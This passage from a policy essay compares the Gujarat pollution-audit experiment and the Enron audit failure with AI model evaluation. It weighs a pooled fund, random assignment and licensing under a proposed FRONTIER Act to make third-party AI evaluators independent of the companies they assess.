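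Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random for the new system, under which:

- auditors were assigned to plants at random
- a central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements
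- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The remaining plants continued to hire their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they were more truthful about the plants assigned to them than about the plants that hired them. This suggests that the auditors knew how to measure pollution correctly but had an incentive not to. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual variation between plants.

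### Does the result apply to AI?

The experiment is a good reason to stop AI companies from choosing their own evaluators, but it doesn't show that a pool would be enough. The researchers introduced central payment, random assignment, repeated measurements and bonuses together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement. A fund that never rechecked an evaluation would copy only part of the combination that worked.

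Rechecking an AI evaluation is harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions. A lenient evaluator can produce a low score without falsifying anything, simply by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities. Detecting this would require a second team with the time and access to try for a higher score. A pooled fund could also pay bounties to anyone who beat an evaluator's score, much as Coefficient Giving suggested for developers' scores.

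These checks would be affordable. At AVERI's budget of about $464,000 per person, a team of four costs about $1.9 million a year. A $150 million fund that spent 10% of its money on rechecking could pay for about eight such teams. But rechecking only works for results that can be measured. When an evaluator judges whether a company's safety plan is adequate, there is no correct measurement to compare the judgment with.

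Random assignment also works less well in a small field. If only three evaluators can run a particular test, each has a one-in-three chance of getting the same company next time, whatever it wrote in its last report. Random assignment therefore removes the financial reward for leniency, but an evaluator may still be lenient because of friendships with the company's staff or hopes of working there.

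The plants in Gujarat probably cut their pollution because the regulator could punish them. An auditor hired under the White House accord has no regulator with that power behind it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so a bad report would be more likely to have consequences.

AI evaluators may also be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were. Many publish their work and depend on their reputations, so false reporting on that scale seems unlikely. A pool would then change the average report less, but it could still matter a great deal when an honest report would delay an important release.

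### Arthur Andersen and Enron

In financial auditing, even a well-known firm can lose its independence when the client pays. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie recount that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client. Enron went bankrupt in 2001, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

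Congress responded by creating a board to supervise the auditors of listed companies and by restricting the consulting they could sell to audit clients. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach, but AI evaluation, unlike accounting, does not yet have detailed rules or a large profession whose members can recognise bad work.

Accountants also risk being sued. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from almost all claims over AI catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Small evaluators probably could not get insurance without this protection, but the protection makes strict government supervision more important.

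### Objections to a pooled system

#### Would AI companies control the fund?

Industries have sometimes inspected themselves well. Koivula and Tlaie draw inspiration from TÜV, Germany's safety inspection system. After a brewery boiler explosion killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. They had a strong interest in careful inspections because they owned the boilers and shared the cost of accidents.

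An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company that caused it, so AI companies have less reason to want strict inspectors. Koivula and Tlaie accept that insuring such risks will be difficult and argue for laws that make developers liable for the harm.

The AI Safety Fund's move from an independent nonprofit to the companies' own industry body shows the risk of relying on a good administrator. A new fund would be better protected if the law required companies to pay at a rate they couldn't change. Companies could still advise on technical questions without voting on who gets the money.

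#### Are there enough qualified evaluators?

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* describes an objection from TechNet, an industry group, that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work.

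Didech is probably right about compliance audits. An accounting firm can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results to the right people. Judging whether those tests were hard enough requires specialists, who are scarce. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract this work while remaining responsible for the whole assessment.

The bill also wouldn't require companies to hire an IVO until a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first one able to take a client. This prevents companies from having to hire evaluators before any are available, but an administration that disliked the law could postpone the requirement by not licensing any. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were.

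#### Could small developers afford it?

Thresholds exempt the smallest developers. A company just over the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would have spent about $1 billion on AI in three years. If each audit needed four people for a year at AVERI's rate, three audits would cost about $5.6 million, or 0.6% of that spending. But the company might have earned only $50 million in that time, and the audits would then cost 11% of its revenue.

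A percentage charge is easier on newcomers. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate, a developer with $100 million a year in capital spending would pay $50,000. Larger companies would in effect subsidise its evaluation, which seems fair if the public benefits from having more competitors.

Thresholds also leave a gap in coverage, since a small developer may eventually be able to build a dangerous model cheaply. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them.

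#### Could a government misuse its control?

A government that controls the money can exclude evaluators it dislikes. Eastland reported that Trump administration officials had been sceptical of the groups best suited to test advanced models because of the groups' ideological leanings. Many of the groups have ties to effective altruism, and the officials' scepticism had nearly ruled out using any outside evaluators.

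Licensing carries the same risk even if companies provide all the money, because an official can refuse or revoke a licence. The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving a federal body control over accreditation and assignments, which is somewhat risky because the Federation itself expects federal agencies to become more partisan. The White House has reportedly put pressure on CAISI, so this concern is not only theoretical.

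Lawmakers could limit the danger by setting the charge on companies by statute, publishing the accreditation criteria, letting rejected evaluators appeal and assigning work by lottery. These measures would not fully protect evaluators from a hostile government, so foundations should keep funding some evaluators outside any official system who can still publish unwelcome results.

### Would audits pay for new evaluation methods?

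Most of the new audits will fund little research because they check only compliance and internal controls. A company could pass the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit with outdated tests, as long as it ran the tests it had promised.

The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would have more reason to develop new tests, because they would have to explain how they planned to keep their methods up to date and could lose their licences if those methods became obsolete. But an IVO that invented a better test might keep it secret from competing IVOs, so other evaluators and the public would benefit less than they do from published research.

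Demand for audits could slow research by drawing away the people who do it. If METR's best staff spent most of their time on yearly assessments, they would have less time to work out how to test the next generation of models.

A pooled fund could prevent this by reserving part of what companies pay into it for research into better tests. If the fund took in $150 million a year, 20% would be $30 million, more than Coefficient Giving spent on its 2023 benchmark call. The fund could require grantees to publish their methods but keep the test tasks private.
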